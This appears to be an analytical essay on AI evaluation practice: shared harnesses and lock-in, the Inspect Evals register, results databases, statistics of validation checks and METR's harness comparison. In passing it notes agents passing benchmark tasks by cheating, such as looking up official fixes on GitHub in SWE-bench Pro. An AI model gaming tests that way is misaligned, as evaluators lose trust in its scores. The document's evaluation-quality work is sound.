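In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits AI's rapid progress to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on public challenges with a leaderboard. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change one part and see if the result improves. He argues that fields with all three practices advance much faster than fields with only one or two.

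On this view, neural networks owe their success to the system that tested them. Donoho suggests that a different design could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012 and would then have attracted the same investment and improved in the same way. He offers this as evidence of the power of the three practices. But if he is right, one contest result determined where billions of dollars went for the next decade, which is what critics of benchmarks fear.

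Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, agrees with Donoho that these practices drive progress, but he also sees a drawback. In a comment that Lotfi and colleagues quote, he compares the field to a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection. It "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning those that people can approach in small, measurable steps, and ignores other goals. Recht's *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) adds that programmers now judge coding agents by using them, and that no leaderboard can determine how good such products are.

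Benchmarks have also worked better than their faults would suggest. Campolo (2025) notes in *State-of-the-Art* that Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, has applied the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" to machine learning. Researchers may train a model however they like if it does well on the test. Statisticians expected this to fail once thousands of people had tuned their models to the same public test data. Yet when researchers retrained the main image models of the 2010s on a deliberately different and messy dataset, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, even though accuracy figures usually don't carry over between datasets.

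This defence is weaker for language models, because a model can rank higher after training on more material like the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

Shared data has led to a new evaluation method at least once in the history of benchmarks. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how, around 1960, Bell Labs researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. One of the researchers, Highleyman, offered copies to other laboratories for the cost of copying and postage. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy was only 19.6% accurate on this data. Bledsoe, one of the inventors, then trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. This was probably the first recorded split between training and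 test data, which is now the basis of nearly all machine learning evaluation.

### Why groups can get stuck with a worse standard

Highleyman called his dataset an "incomplete" and "temporary standard", but other researchers adopted it as the usual test. Economists have studied how a stopgap can last when it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway, for example, benefits from using the same track gauge as connecting lines.

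Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups use an old harness. It is worth 10 points to each group, plus 1 for every other group that uses it, because they can compare scores and share repairs. Each group therefore gets 10 + 9 = 19 points. A new harness is worth 14 points, plus 1 for every other user. If all ten groups moved to it, each would get 23 points, but a group that moved alone would get only 14, so no group wants to go first.

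If three groups move together, each gets 16 points at first, 3 fewer than before. A fourth group now does slightly better by joining them (17 points) than by staying (16). Each further move makes the next more attractive, until all ten groups have moved and each gets 23 points. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that early adopters can bear an unfair share of the burden of such a change, which can prevent it.

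They also describe the opposite problem, in which users switch too readily because the old standard is losing support. Suppose one of the ten groups values the new harness at only 8 points. After the other nine switch, the group gets 10 points by staying and 17 by following them, so it follows and ends up with less than the 19 points it had before anyone moved.

The groups in the example might avoid the trap if they knew one another's preferences. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that firms with identical preferences and complete information don't get stuck with an inferior standard. The first group can move because it knows that the others will follow. But if it suspects that they value the new harness at only 8, it has reason to wait. Public announcements, such as Apollo Research's about its move to Inspect, can therefore help.

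Chance can also decide which standard a field adopts. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that random early events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't the best. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes a version in which users arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer either technology.

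Suppose half of newcomers use multiple-choice tests and value harness A at 10 points and harness B at 6. The other half test agents and value A at 6 and B at 10. Each existing user of a harness adds 1 point to its value. If the first five newcomers all use multiple-choice tests, a 1 in 32 chance, they all choose A. A newcomer who tests agents then values A at 6 + 5 = 11 and B at 10, so it also chooses A, as does everyone after it. Other orders of arrival take longer, but one harness eventually leads by five users, and every later newcomer chooses it.

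Evaluation harnesses are easier to abandon than railway gauges because a laboratory can install two on the same computer, as METR did when it compared Vivaria with Inspect. More generally, the economist Margolis has complained that people treat new technologies as so different from older goods that they need their own economic concepts. Lock-in is a bigger concern for benchmarks than for software, because a new model's score means little without earlier scores on the same test. Orr and Kang report that improved datasets often end up supplementing the famous ones they were meant to replace.

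### When everyone hears the same bad news

A well-connected field can also reject a good method too soon. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which more connected research communities agree faster but are less likely to reach the right answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the usual safety test catches 50% of unsafe models and a new one catches 60%, but nobody knows this yet. If one group tries the new test on ten unsafe models, there is a 17% chance that it catches four or fewer and so looks worse than the old test. If every other group hears about a poor result like this and loses interest, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

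Now suppose two research communities don't follow each other's work. Each runs its own trial, and the chance that both give up on the new test is only about 3%. But they duplicate some work, and a community that gave up must wait for news from the other. If the new test caught 90% of unsafe models, the chance of a misleading trial would be about 1 in 7,000, so keeping the communities apart would achieve almost nothing. Separation helps most when a new method is only slightly better than the old one.

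Zollman's result is about how findings spread, not about sharing software. Groups that use the same harness can still try different tests, and using separate harnesses would not stop them from all reading the same discouraging paper. The danger is greater if a repository's maintainers reject a new test after one weak trial, because most users will then never try it.

### Did multiple-choice harnesses delay the testing of agents?

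The change from testing chatbots to testing agents is the best available check on whether shared tools hold back evaluation research. The early shared harnesses suited short-answer questions but not agent tests. If researchers had been locked into those harnesses, agent tests should have appeared late or attracted few users.

Standardisation does not seem to have held back new evaluation methods. METR built Vivaria in 2023, and Inspect followed in May 2024 and soon attracted users. TAU-bench and HAL each came with their own software for testing agents. Zhao and colleagues found 57 harnesses to study, so no single tool had kept others out. The difficulty Allaire described in setting up agent benchmarks came from a lack of shared software.

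The example of the ten groups helps to explain why groups were so willing to leave the old harnesses. To a group that wants to test agents, a harness that can't run them is worth close to 0 points, not 10. Even with nine other users it is worth only about 9, so the group will switch to the new harness even if no other group does, and get 14. Inspect also runs older tests such as HellaSwag, which made switching easier.

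Lock-in is more likely to delay modest improvements, where the old tool still meets most needs. Reporting the uncertainty around a score might be an example. Statisticians have long known how to do it, but fewer than a quarter of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied support it. Those harnesses come from many separate teams, though, so a shared standard can't be the whole explanation. Many developers may not have wanted the feature.

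Recht (2025) opposes mandatory significance tests, arguing that they would quickly stifle progress and that systematic errors matter more than chance variation. The only rule he wants is a stronger norm of openness about code, data and models. The faults in DROP and TAU-bench support his point about systematic errors. But error bars stop readers from making too much of a two-point lead, and a harness can print them without forcing anyone to use them.

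A default setting of this kind can even help new methods. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) that automating a routine method frees people to think about harder questions. His example is linear regression, which researchers can now run without solving the equations themselves, though he accepts that they may then not understand what they are running. Similarly, a shared harness could give evaluation researchers more time to invent tests, but leave fewer of them able to see what is wrong with the old ones.

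CAISI, which uses Inspect, has adopted at least one newer method. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that CAISI combined a model's results across benchmarks using item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model, and estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The model did well on benchmarks its developer had reported but worse on a set CAISI had chosen in advance and held back. This is only weak evidence that a shared harness leaves room for new methods, because the calculation starts after the harness has produced its scores. A method that needs the harness to record something new would be a harder test.

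Agents were also a favourable case, because the need was obvious and governments and well-funded organisations could pay engineers to meet it. A small group with an unusual idea might have given up because its test didn't fit the popular software, and a list of successful frameworks would not include that test.

The growing number of benchmarks also doesn't show whether standardisation holds back new methods, because a new benchmark can reuse an old method. A hundred new multiple-choice exams, for example, would add no new method. Campolo observes that when models approach the top score on a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one.

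A better study would apply Koch and Peterson's approach to evaluation. It would sort papers by how they test models, such as multiple-choice questions, judge models, agent tasks or trials with people, and check whether the range of methods narrows as a harness becomes popular. It would also need interviews with researchers who abandoned a method, and records of what repositories rejected. Inspect Evals' move to a register in May 2026 allows a before-and-after comparison of the tests people submit. But models were also improving, so a rise in agent tests might have happened anyway. Comparing fields that have a dominant harness with fields that don't would help separate the two effects.

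## Should evaluations live in one repository or many?

Researchers can organise shared evaluations in three ways. One team can keep every implementation in a single code base, as Inspect Evals did until May 2026. A register can list evaluations that separate teams maintain in their own repositories. Or groups can keep their own harnesses and benchmark code and share only their results, in a common format.

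| What goes wrong | Single code base | Register | Common results format |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation has a scoring bug | Everyone who runs it gets wrong scores | Everyone who runs it gets wrong scores | Only the groups using that code get wrong scores, and other groups' scores may expose the bug |
| Maintainers give up | The whole collection stops getting repairs | One evaluation stops getting repairs, or disappears if its owner deletes it | One harness stops getting repairs, but its old results survive |
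| Someone releases a bad update | It can break other evaluations in the package | It affects one evaluation, and only once the register lists the new version | It affects one harness's new results, or many records if the fault is in the code that converts them |

A register limits the damage from bad updates and abandoned projects but does little about wrong scores. A common format is better for exposing wrong scores, if different groups run the same benchmark with separate code. The structures can be combined. Inspect Evals, for example, now has both an old code base and a register, and its users can convert their results to a common format.

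### Why Inspect Evals stopped accepting code

Inspect Evals started as a set of examples for people learning to use Inspect. Its maintainers describe two conflicts that became unmanageable as it grew past 120 evaluations.

One trade-off is between stability and ease of use. An evaluation gives stable results only if the software libraries it depends on stay the same, so a careful author fixes the version of each library. But if one evaluation needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, a user can't install both in one package. Ten evaluations make 45 pairs that could clash this way, and 120 make 7,140. Giving each evaluation its own isolated software environment would avoid the clashes, but the maintainers found this less convenient for developers and users.

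The package still shows signs of this conflict. Version 0.30.0, from November 2026, sets a minimum version for most of its libraries instead of an exact one, so two people who install it months apart can end up with different software. One evaluation, SciKnowEval, doesn't run on Python 3.13 or later because of a library it needs. That failure is obvious, but Arcadia Impact warned in 2025 that library changes can also make evaluations "start working differently, without being noticed".

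The other conflict is between quality and accessibility. Users want evaluations they can rely on, but thorough checks take up maintainers' time and discourage contributors. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on schedule. It also warned that most reviews and bug fixes would nearly stop if it had to cut engineers for lack of money.

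The maintainers cite as a precedent Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers (unrelated to Stanford's HELM). Its packages, called charts, started out in one repository, which grew too large to sustain. Charts are now in their authors' own repositories, and a website called Artifact Hub helps users find them.

This is good evidence that a single code base becomes hard to maintain. It is weaker evidence that a register will keep evaluations accurate, because users notice a failed installation much sooner than a silent error.

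### What an evaluation needs to get in

Since 8 May 2026, authors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and sent Inspect Evals a short file that points to the code. The maintainers require each evaluation to depend on Inspect, mark each task with a label that Inspect recognises, and include a standard file that lists what to install. It must also fix the version of any outside material it uses, such as a dataset.

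The Inspect Evals user guide leaves out the last requirement, and none of the automated checks it describes covers outside data. This gap is significant because changes in outside data often cause task drift. Even fixing the dataset's version wouldn't have kept lm-eval's maths test working when Hugging Face took down the MATH dataset, because that doesn't save a copy of the data.

The register fixes the version of each evaluation's own code. Each entry gives the 40-character identifier of one saved snapshot, which users download and install with its libraries separately from other evaluations. An update to one evaluation therefore can't break another, and a bad update reaches people who follow the register's instructions only after somebody changes the entry.

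Good updates also have to wait until someone changes the entry. If an author fixes a scorer in June but nobody changes the entry until September, people who follow the instructions will get wrong scores for three more months, even though the corrected code is public.

Automated checks confirm that a submission has the right format, its repository is public, the snapshot exists and its name is unique. For new entries and major changes, Claude then checks that the code contains a dataset and a scorer, matches its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. Failing these checks blocks a submission, though maintainers can overrule Claude.

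An evaluation could pass all of these checks even if its scorer marks right answers wrong. Inspect Evals has guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors no longer have to meet them. The maintainers plan to show users how well each evaluation follows the guidelines and may later set minimum standards. Until they set those standards, the register depends on users to read the quality information and act on it. Many users probably won't do so, given that Gururaja and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed mostly trusted shared tools without checking them.

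The looser rules do allow unusual tests. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes the older policy, under which maintainers generally turned down individuals' tests that had not been published or adopted elsewhere. The nurse in the earlier example could now get her drug-dose test listed if someone helped her write it for Inspect.

### What the register leaves shared

Everyone who runs a registered evaluation still runs the same code, so a bug in its scorer misleads as many people as it would have in the old package. The evaluations also all run on Inspect, so moving them into separate repositories doesn't protect them from faults in Inspect itself. For example, UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on 31 October, for a fault in how Inspect handled agents running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. When such an agent reached its limit, Inspect could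 end the whole attempt instead of just stopping the agent.

Keeping evaluations in a register instead of one package may make a bug in Inspect last longer. A single release of the package can move every evaluation to a corrected version of Inspect. In a register, some authors may pin their evaluations to an old version and never update them, so two registered evaluations could run on different versions of Inspect, one with the bug and one without.

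The index is another shared part. If its maintainers stopped working on it, the listed evaluations would still exist, but users would lose the main way to find them and learn which snapshot to use. The index stores a pointer to each repository, not a copy, so an author who deletes a repository breaks its entry. The check that a repository is accessible runs when someone submits or changes an entry, so it could miss a later deletion.

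A register can also list several implementations of one benchmark so users can compare them. The UK AI Security Institute's index of evaluations for Inspect already includes two versions of SWE-bench Verified, from different packages, and two versions of SWE-bench Pro, each with 731 tasks. One of the SWE-bench Pro versions hides the project's history and blocks access to GitHub so that agents can't look up the official fix. A higher score on the other version could therefore reflect cheating, but a reader who saw only the benchmark's name wouldn't know which version produced the score.

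Most of the old risks remain for the evaluations that were in the package before May, which Inspect Evals still maintains there. The contribution guide written after the switch welcomed bug fixes from the community. By version 0.30.0, however, the maintainers accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance, and asked everyone else to report problems and upload logs. This may protect the package from careless changes, but it makes repairs depend more on a small team.

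### Sharing results instead of code

Every Eval Ever leaves each group's software alone and standardises only the record of what happened. By 4 May 2026, Batzner and colleagues had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. Each record has four main parts:

- who produced the result, and whether they also developed the model
- which model they tested, and which company or software ran it
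- settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are
- the score, what it measures and whether higher is better

An optional file holds each question, reply and score. The original converters handled HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, and volunteers have since added others for public leaderboards.

For example, the database accepts both MMLU scores from the LLaMA-65B dispute and records which harness produced each, so readers wouldn't need an investigation like Hugging Face's to learn that the harnesses differed.

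Records can also show that two numbers with the same name measure different things. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs calculate it per token and others per word:

perplexity = e^(total loss / number of tokens or words)

Batzner and colleagues report perplexity per token and per word for two models. Per token, Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 and OPT-6.7B scores 10.86, so Llama's perplexity is about 50% lower. Per word, the scores are 8.79 and 12.29, so Llama's is only 28% lower. The predictions are the same in both cases, but Llama splits the text into more tokens than OPT does, so its total loss is averaged over a larger number of tokens. Comparing Llama's per-token score with OPT's per-word score would exaggerate the gap even more.

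In the most detailed test, Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official ones, question by question. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark in which models decide whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sets had 1,000 questions with the same IDs, but none of the questions were the same. A newer version of pandas, a popular data library, had reordered the rows before HELM drew its sample. Matching by ID would have compared answers to different questions. Every Eval Ever avoided this by matching on the text of the question and its answer.

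Pythia-6.9B scored zero on a reasoning test in HELM's official records because all its replies were empty. The model had produced text, but each reply began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. A rerun that used different software to run the model got real replies, with low but nonzero scores.

Other disagreements were probably harmless. About 92% of the marks matched on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge. It uses random sampling, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If the chance of a right answer is *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With a 4% chance on every question, they would agree 92.3% of the time even if nothing had gone wrong.

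IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* quotes Leshem Choshen, one of the project's leaders: "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light." That can happen only if at least two groups report the same test, which *Evaluation Cards* found to be rare. The records also need enough detail to explain a discrepancy, but about 98% of them don't identify the platform that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's own files to explain Pythia's empty replies.

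Even finding two scores for the same model can be difficult. The list of the most-tested models includes "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604, so a search for one spelling could miss about half of these results.

A shared database also creates new parts that many results depend on. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. If its numbers were systematically wrong, most of the database would be wrong too. The converters are also shared. When a question in lm-eval's logs has no numeric score, the converter gives it zero and marks it wrong. HAL's harness similarly recorded ungraded airline conversations as failures.

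Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. The project plans to add each correction as a new record linked to the old one, and to keep retracted records in place with a warning. This resembles Liu's proposal to store known errors with the data, but researchers would still need to download the database again to see a new warning.

### Community-reported scores on Hugging Face

Hugging Face launched a related system in February 2026. Anyone can submit a score for any model, and the site collects the scores into a leaderboard on each benchmark's page and records who added or changed a score and when (*Community Evals*, 2026). Hugging Face acknowledges that this will not stop developers from training on test questions.

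Anyone can report scores, but Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that a model's author can remove a disputed score submitted by someone else, and that a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. Authors have more reason to dispute low scores than high ones, so the remaining scores could make models look better than they are. Every Eval Ever's rule against deletion is better in this respect.

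Each benchmark on Hugging Face can name only one official framework, and a score gets a "verified" badge only if the test ran on Hugging Face's service with Inspect. The badge is useful evidence that somebody ran the test, but the score could still be wrong because of a bug in Inspect or in the benchmark's settings. The documentation's example for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, specifies OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, so everyone who copied those settings would get the same judging mistakes.

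The two systems can exchange data. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores for four benchmarks to Hugging Face, links each one to its full record and flags any score already there that differs. It also mentions a "verified" tick on the coalition's own site, which means only that the result came from the organisation's official account. Readers could easily confuse this tick with Hugging Face's badge.

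### Would running the tests on many computers help?

*InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes running evaluations on computers owned by different people and recording the results on a blockchain. Repeated runs of one model on HumanEval had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points, while the scores of the leaderboard's top ten models had a standard deviation of only 0.91. The proposed system varies the hardware, the sampling settings and the selection of questions, which reduced the standard deviation between runs to 0.28. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce it to 1.67/√10, or about 0.53, so most of the improvement doesn't require a blockchain.

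Participants deposit tokens and commit to their scores before seeing anyone else's, which makes copying harder. The system then pays them according to how close they are to the median score, *M*. A participant who reports *s* gets a weight of

*w* = e^(−(*s* − *M*)² / 2*σ*²),

where *σ* depends on how widely the scores are spread.

This discourages people from inventing scores, but it could also penalize someone who fixes a bug. Suppose nine participants use a faulty scorer and report about 68, while a tenth repairs it and reports the correct score of 70. If *σ* is 0.5, the tenth participant's weight is e⁻⁸, so they receive about 1/3,000 of the payment for a score at the median. The network would be more useful for finding errors if some participants ran separately written scorers and the system paid people to investigate large disagreements.

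## Which checks catch errors before they spread?

When a maintainer finds a bug before release, everyone who would have installed the evaluation benefits, so an early check is worth more to users as a group than to any one of them. But checks differ a lot in which bugs they catch, and some catch fewer than they seem to.

### What Inspect Evals checked in 2025

Abbas and colleagues describe several checks that Inspect Evals used when it still accepted new code. Volunteers worked in pairs and tested each other's implementations on part of the data. Unit tests ran small pieces of code, such as a scorer, on invented inputs with known answers. Other tests checked that outside resources, such as Hugging Face datasets, were still available. People also read logs to check that a frontier model or a human could complete the tasks. They looked for broken tools, which lower scores, and for shortcuts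 that let a model pass without doing the task.

Unit tests take little compute because they don't need a real model, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. If every made-up reply in the tests ends with "Final answer is", they won't reveal that the scorer rejects a boxed answer. Faults can also come from how two pieces of code interact, even when each works properly alone. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, describe a harness they built with one part in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict from the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and a look at the outputs all missed the fault, and Gilda and Gilda found it only by searching through the database.

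Reading logs can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, but it is slow. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for coding agents, describes automated scanners that do some of the reading. They flag attempts that failed because of a rate limit or because of how a correct answer was formatted, and attempts that succeeded by cheating. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* allowed contributors to limit this analysis to 100 random attempts per model. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 3% of attempts, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects 1%. Even when the sample includes a fault, the scanner may not recognise it.

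Inspect Evals still requires people who repair one of its older evaluations to add unit tests and try the repair on a few questions, but it doesn't require these checks for newly registered evaluations.

### How large a bug can a 5% check find?

The last check in 2025 was a comparison with published results. Contributors ran frontier models on the new implementation, and the scores had to be within 5% of those from the reference implementation. They were supposed to use the whole dataset if they could, but often used a random 10% to 20% of it, or as much as they could run for $100.

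Suppose 5% means five percentage points, the reference score is exactly 70%, and the contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so the allowed gap is 1.09 standard errors. The table uses the normal approximation and keeps the same standard error for the faulty versions.

| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A correct implementation fails | 28% | under 0.1% |
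| A bug that costs 4 points passes | 56% | 75% |
| A bug that costs 10 points passes | 14% | under 0.1% |

With 100 questions, the check rejects more than a quarter of correct implementations and accepts more than half of those with the smaller, 4-point bug. With 1,000 questions, it catches large bugs, but the 4-point bug is more likely to pass because 4 points is inside the limit and noise is less likely to push the score outside it. The limit therefore has to shrink as the sample grows. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 3 points, a correct implementation would fail about 4% of the time and the 4-point bug would pass about 25% of the time.

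Abbas and colleagues report that contributors fairly often had to investigate a mismatch, and they blame papers that omit settings such as the temperature. Missing settings are probably part of the reason, but in the example chance alone would cause a mismatch in 28% of cases. Contributors also have to be careful about retrying, because drawing 100 new questions after each failure gives the 10-point bug a 36% chance of passing within three tries.

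The check is even weaker for agent evaluations, which may have only a few dozen tasks. An agent that should succeed on 10% of tasks will fail all 20 tasks in a random sample about 12% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the code is broken. Inspect Evals told contributors to read the logs in such cases.

Later instructions in *AGENTS.md* recommend spending at most $5 per model and running at least 20 questions. At 70% accuracy, 20 questions give a standard error of about 10 points. The instructions also call for three models from at least two companies, which is a good way to check that the code runs but a weak test of whether the score is right.

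### Scoring the same replies twice

Most of this noise comes from the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's replies. A contributor can remove both by saving one set of replies and scoring it with the new code and the reference code. Let *dᵢ* be the difference between the two marks on question *i*. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of paired comparison for testing whether one model is better than another, with a standard error of

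SE = SD(*d*) / √*N*,

where *N* is the number of questions. The formula works just as well for comparing two scorers. If the new one wrongly rejects 4 replies out of 100 and they agree on the rest, the standard error is about 2 points instead of 4.6.

For scorers that follow fixed rules, nobody needs a significance test, because two correct ones should agree on every clear-cut reply. If a bug changes the mark on 4% of replies, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 100 saved replies will expose it. Comparing average scores would have caught the same bug only 44% of the time. The paired check also finds bugs that cancel out, such as a scorer that wrongly accepts three replies and wrongly rejects three others. And it costs almost nothing once the replies exist. (A judge model can give different verdicts on the same reply, so some disagreement is normal there.)

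The method tests only the scorer, though, so it would miss a faulty prompt template or a cap that cuts off long replies. Contributors can check the prompts by printing and comparing the exact text that the two implementations would send to the model, which also needs no model calls.

A bigger problem is that the reference may be wrong, as DROP's official code was. An exact copy of a buggy scorer will agree with it on every reply. Comparing averages can even lead to rejecting a scorer that fixes the bug. If the reference reports 70% because of a bug and the true score is 78%, a correct scorer tested on 100 questions will fail the 5-point check about three-quarters of the time, while one that copies the bug will fail only 28% of the time.

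When two scorers disagree about a reply, someone should read the reply rather than automatically change the new code. This takes little reading if the scorers disagree on four replies out of 100. To find a bug that both scorers share, a person has to mark some replies without seeing either scorer's verdict.

Some checks don't need a reference. For example, an agent that does nothing should score zero. Running one would have exposed the TAU-bench tasks that pass if the database is unchanged and the RoboCasa task that counted as complete before the robot moved.

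### When should a change break comparison with old scores?

Scores from before and after a bug fix may not be comparable, so Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every task a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could alter the score that the same model would get, such as a change to the data, the prompt, the scorer or settings that affect the model, or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when users have to run the task differently, for example because a setting has a new name. Old scores therefore stay comparable when a task moves from 3-A to 3-B, but not when it moves from 3-A to 4-A.

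Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, as an example. The benchmark moved from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, partly because the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes. In the guide's made-up results, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. Some of that gap could come from the extra time. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 in the example gives 92.0%, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of GPT-4o's score, so the example doesn't show that either model is better.

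A user can rerun the old models on the new version of the benchmark or run the new model on the old version. Rerunning old models is expensive and sometimes impossible, since companies withdraw them. Using the old version is cheaper but keeps its bugs. If only the scorer has changed, re-grading saved replies avoids both problems, provided the re-grading code works. It didn't work for τ²-bench's telecom tasks.

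The version number of the whole package is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a scorer fix as a "patch", the smallest kind of update. Users of ordinary software install patches without worrying, but a scorer patch can change a published score. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* adopts the same three-part convention for its datasets. Programmers would normally expect 2.1 to be compatible with 2.0, yet the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 moved some agents' scores by up to 12 points.

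A task's version number works only if somebody notices that a change matters and updates the number. Even then, results with the same number may not be comparable, because the number doesn't cover changes to Inspect, other libraries or a judge model that a company updates on its own servers. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* is therefore too optimistic when it states that results are comparable if their logs share the same number. The logs do list the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals, so readers can check those as well. lm-eval's documentation also lists versioning as a feature, but the user who swapped in another copy of MATH got a results table with the old version number.

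The rule can also be too strict. When an evaluation contains several tasks, Inspect Evals raises all their version numbers together, so fixing one task makes the others look changed too. If this happens often, users may start to ignore the version numbers. A changelog helps, and so would a short note on how many verdicts changed when the maintainers re-graded a set of saved replies.

Gilda and Gilda would go further and give every score an expiry date. They argue that a score is a claim about a model and should come with the strength of its evidence, the tasks and languages it covers, and how long it remains valid. After that date, readers should treat the result as uncertain but not disproved. Records need version numbers too. Gilda and Gilda revised the output format of their own harness 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis needed information that the old format didn't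 include.

An expiry date could help with changes that nobody records, such as test questions slowly leaking into training data, but it would do nothing about an answer key that was wrong from the start. Gilda and Gilda suggest that a crowd's ratings might stay valid for weeks and a controlled study for months, but they leave measuring how fast results go stale to future work. They also admit that teams could rerun a benchmark just to renew the date.

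Another of their proposals could make scoring bugs more harmful. Where safety is at stake, they would judge a model by its lowest score instead of its average, so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. Among 54 models on ten HELM tests, the top five by average and the top five by lowest score had no model in common. A scorer bug that lowers one of the ten scores usually has a small effect on the average, but it could completely determine the lowest score. Anyone who uses the lowest score should first check the scorer that produced it.

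### What a second harness can and can't find

Running the same tasks on another harness is a check that takes more resources, and METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect is the best-documented example. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for five models on the old task set and for three of them on the new one.

| Time horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Change | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
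|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | – | – |

Some of the changes on the old tasks are large, but they go in both directions, so neither harness consistently gave higher scores. Vivaria gave the higher success rate on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31. Only three of these differences were statistically significant, and METR found no pattern in the outliers.

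METR changed its tasks and its harness at the same time, and its published estimates changed more than most of those in the table. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes most of this to the tasks and to chance. The figures for o3 support that explanation. Switching to the new tasks while staying on Vivaria raised its estimate from 94 to 116 minutes, and switching the harness as well raised it only to 119.

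This is good evidence that neither harness had a fault large enough to change METR's conclusions. It says less about the parts that both sets of runs shared, including the tasks and the statistics METR applied afterwards. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in those statistics, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t* is

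*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The code was supposed to find the values that best fit the results, but it also subtracted a penalty for large values of *β*, which made every curve too flat.

For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, its time horizon is 2 × 4, or 8 hours. If *β* is 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, its time horizon is 2 × 4^(1/0.9), or about 9.3 hours. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Comparing Vivaria with Inspect could not have revealed the mistake, because the same penalty applied to the results from both.

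Analysing the same results in a different way takes much less work than running a second harness. METR tried several other curves for Claude Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. It also altered the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, because removing the model's few failures on very easy tasks made its curve steeper. A score that falls when performance improves is a clear warning about the method, and METR could discover this without any new runs.

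### Auditing a benchmark from its documents

Most users lack the resources to rerun a benchmark, so some researchers have tried to judge its quality from what its developers publish. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether the developers had involved experts, released their code and listed a contact person. Two people reviewed each benchmark, which received 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion.

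The results showed that benchmarks were hard to check at the time. For 17 of the 24, the developers had released no easy script for reproducing their original results, and for another four the scripts reproduced only part of them. Fourteen had no repeated runs or measure of uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, and GPQA got 11.0, but companies were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference.

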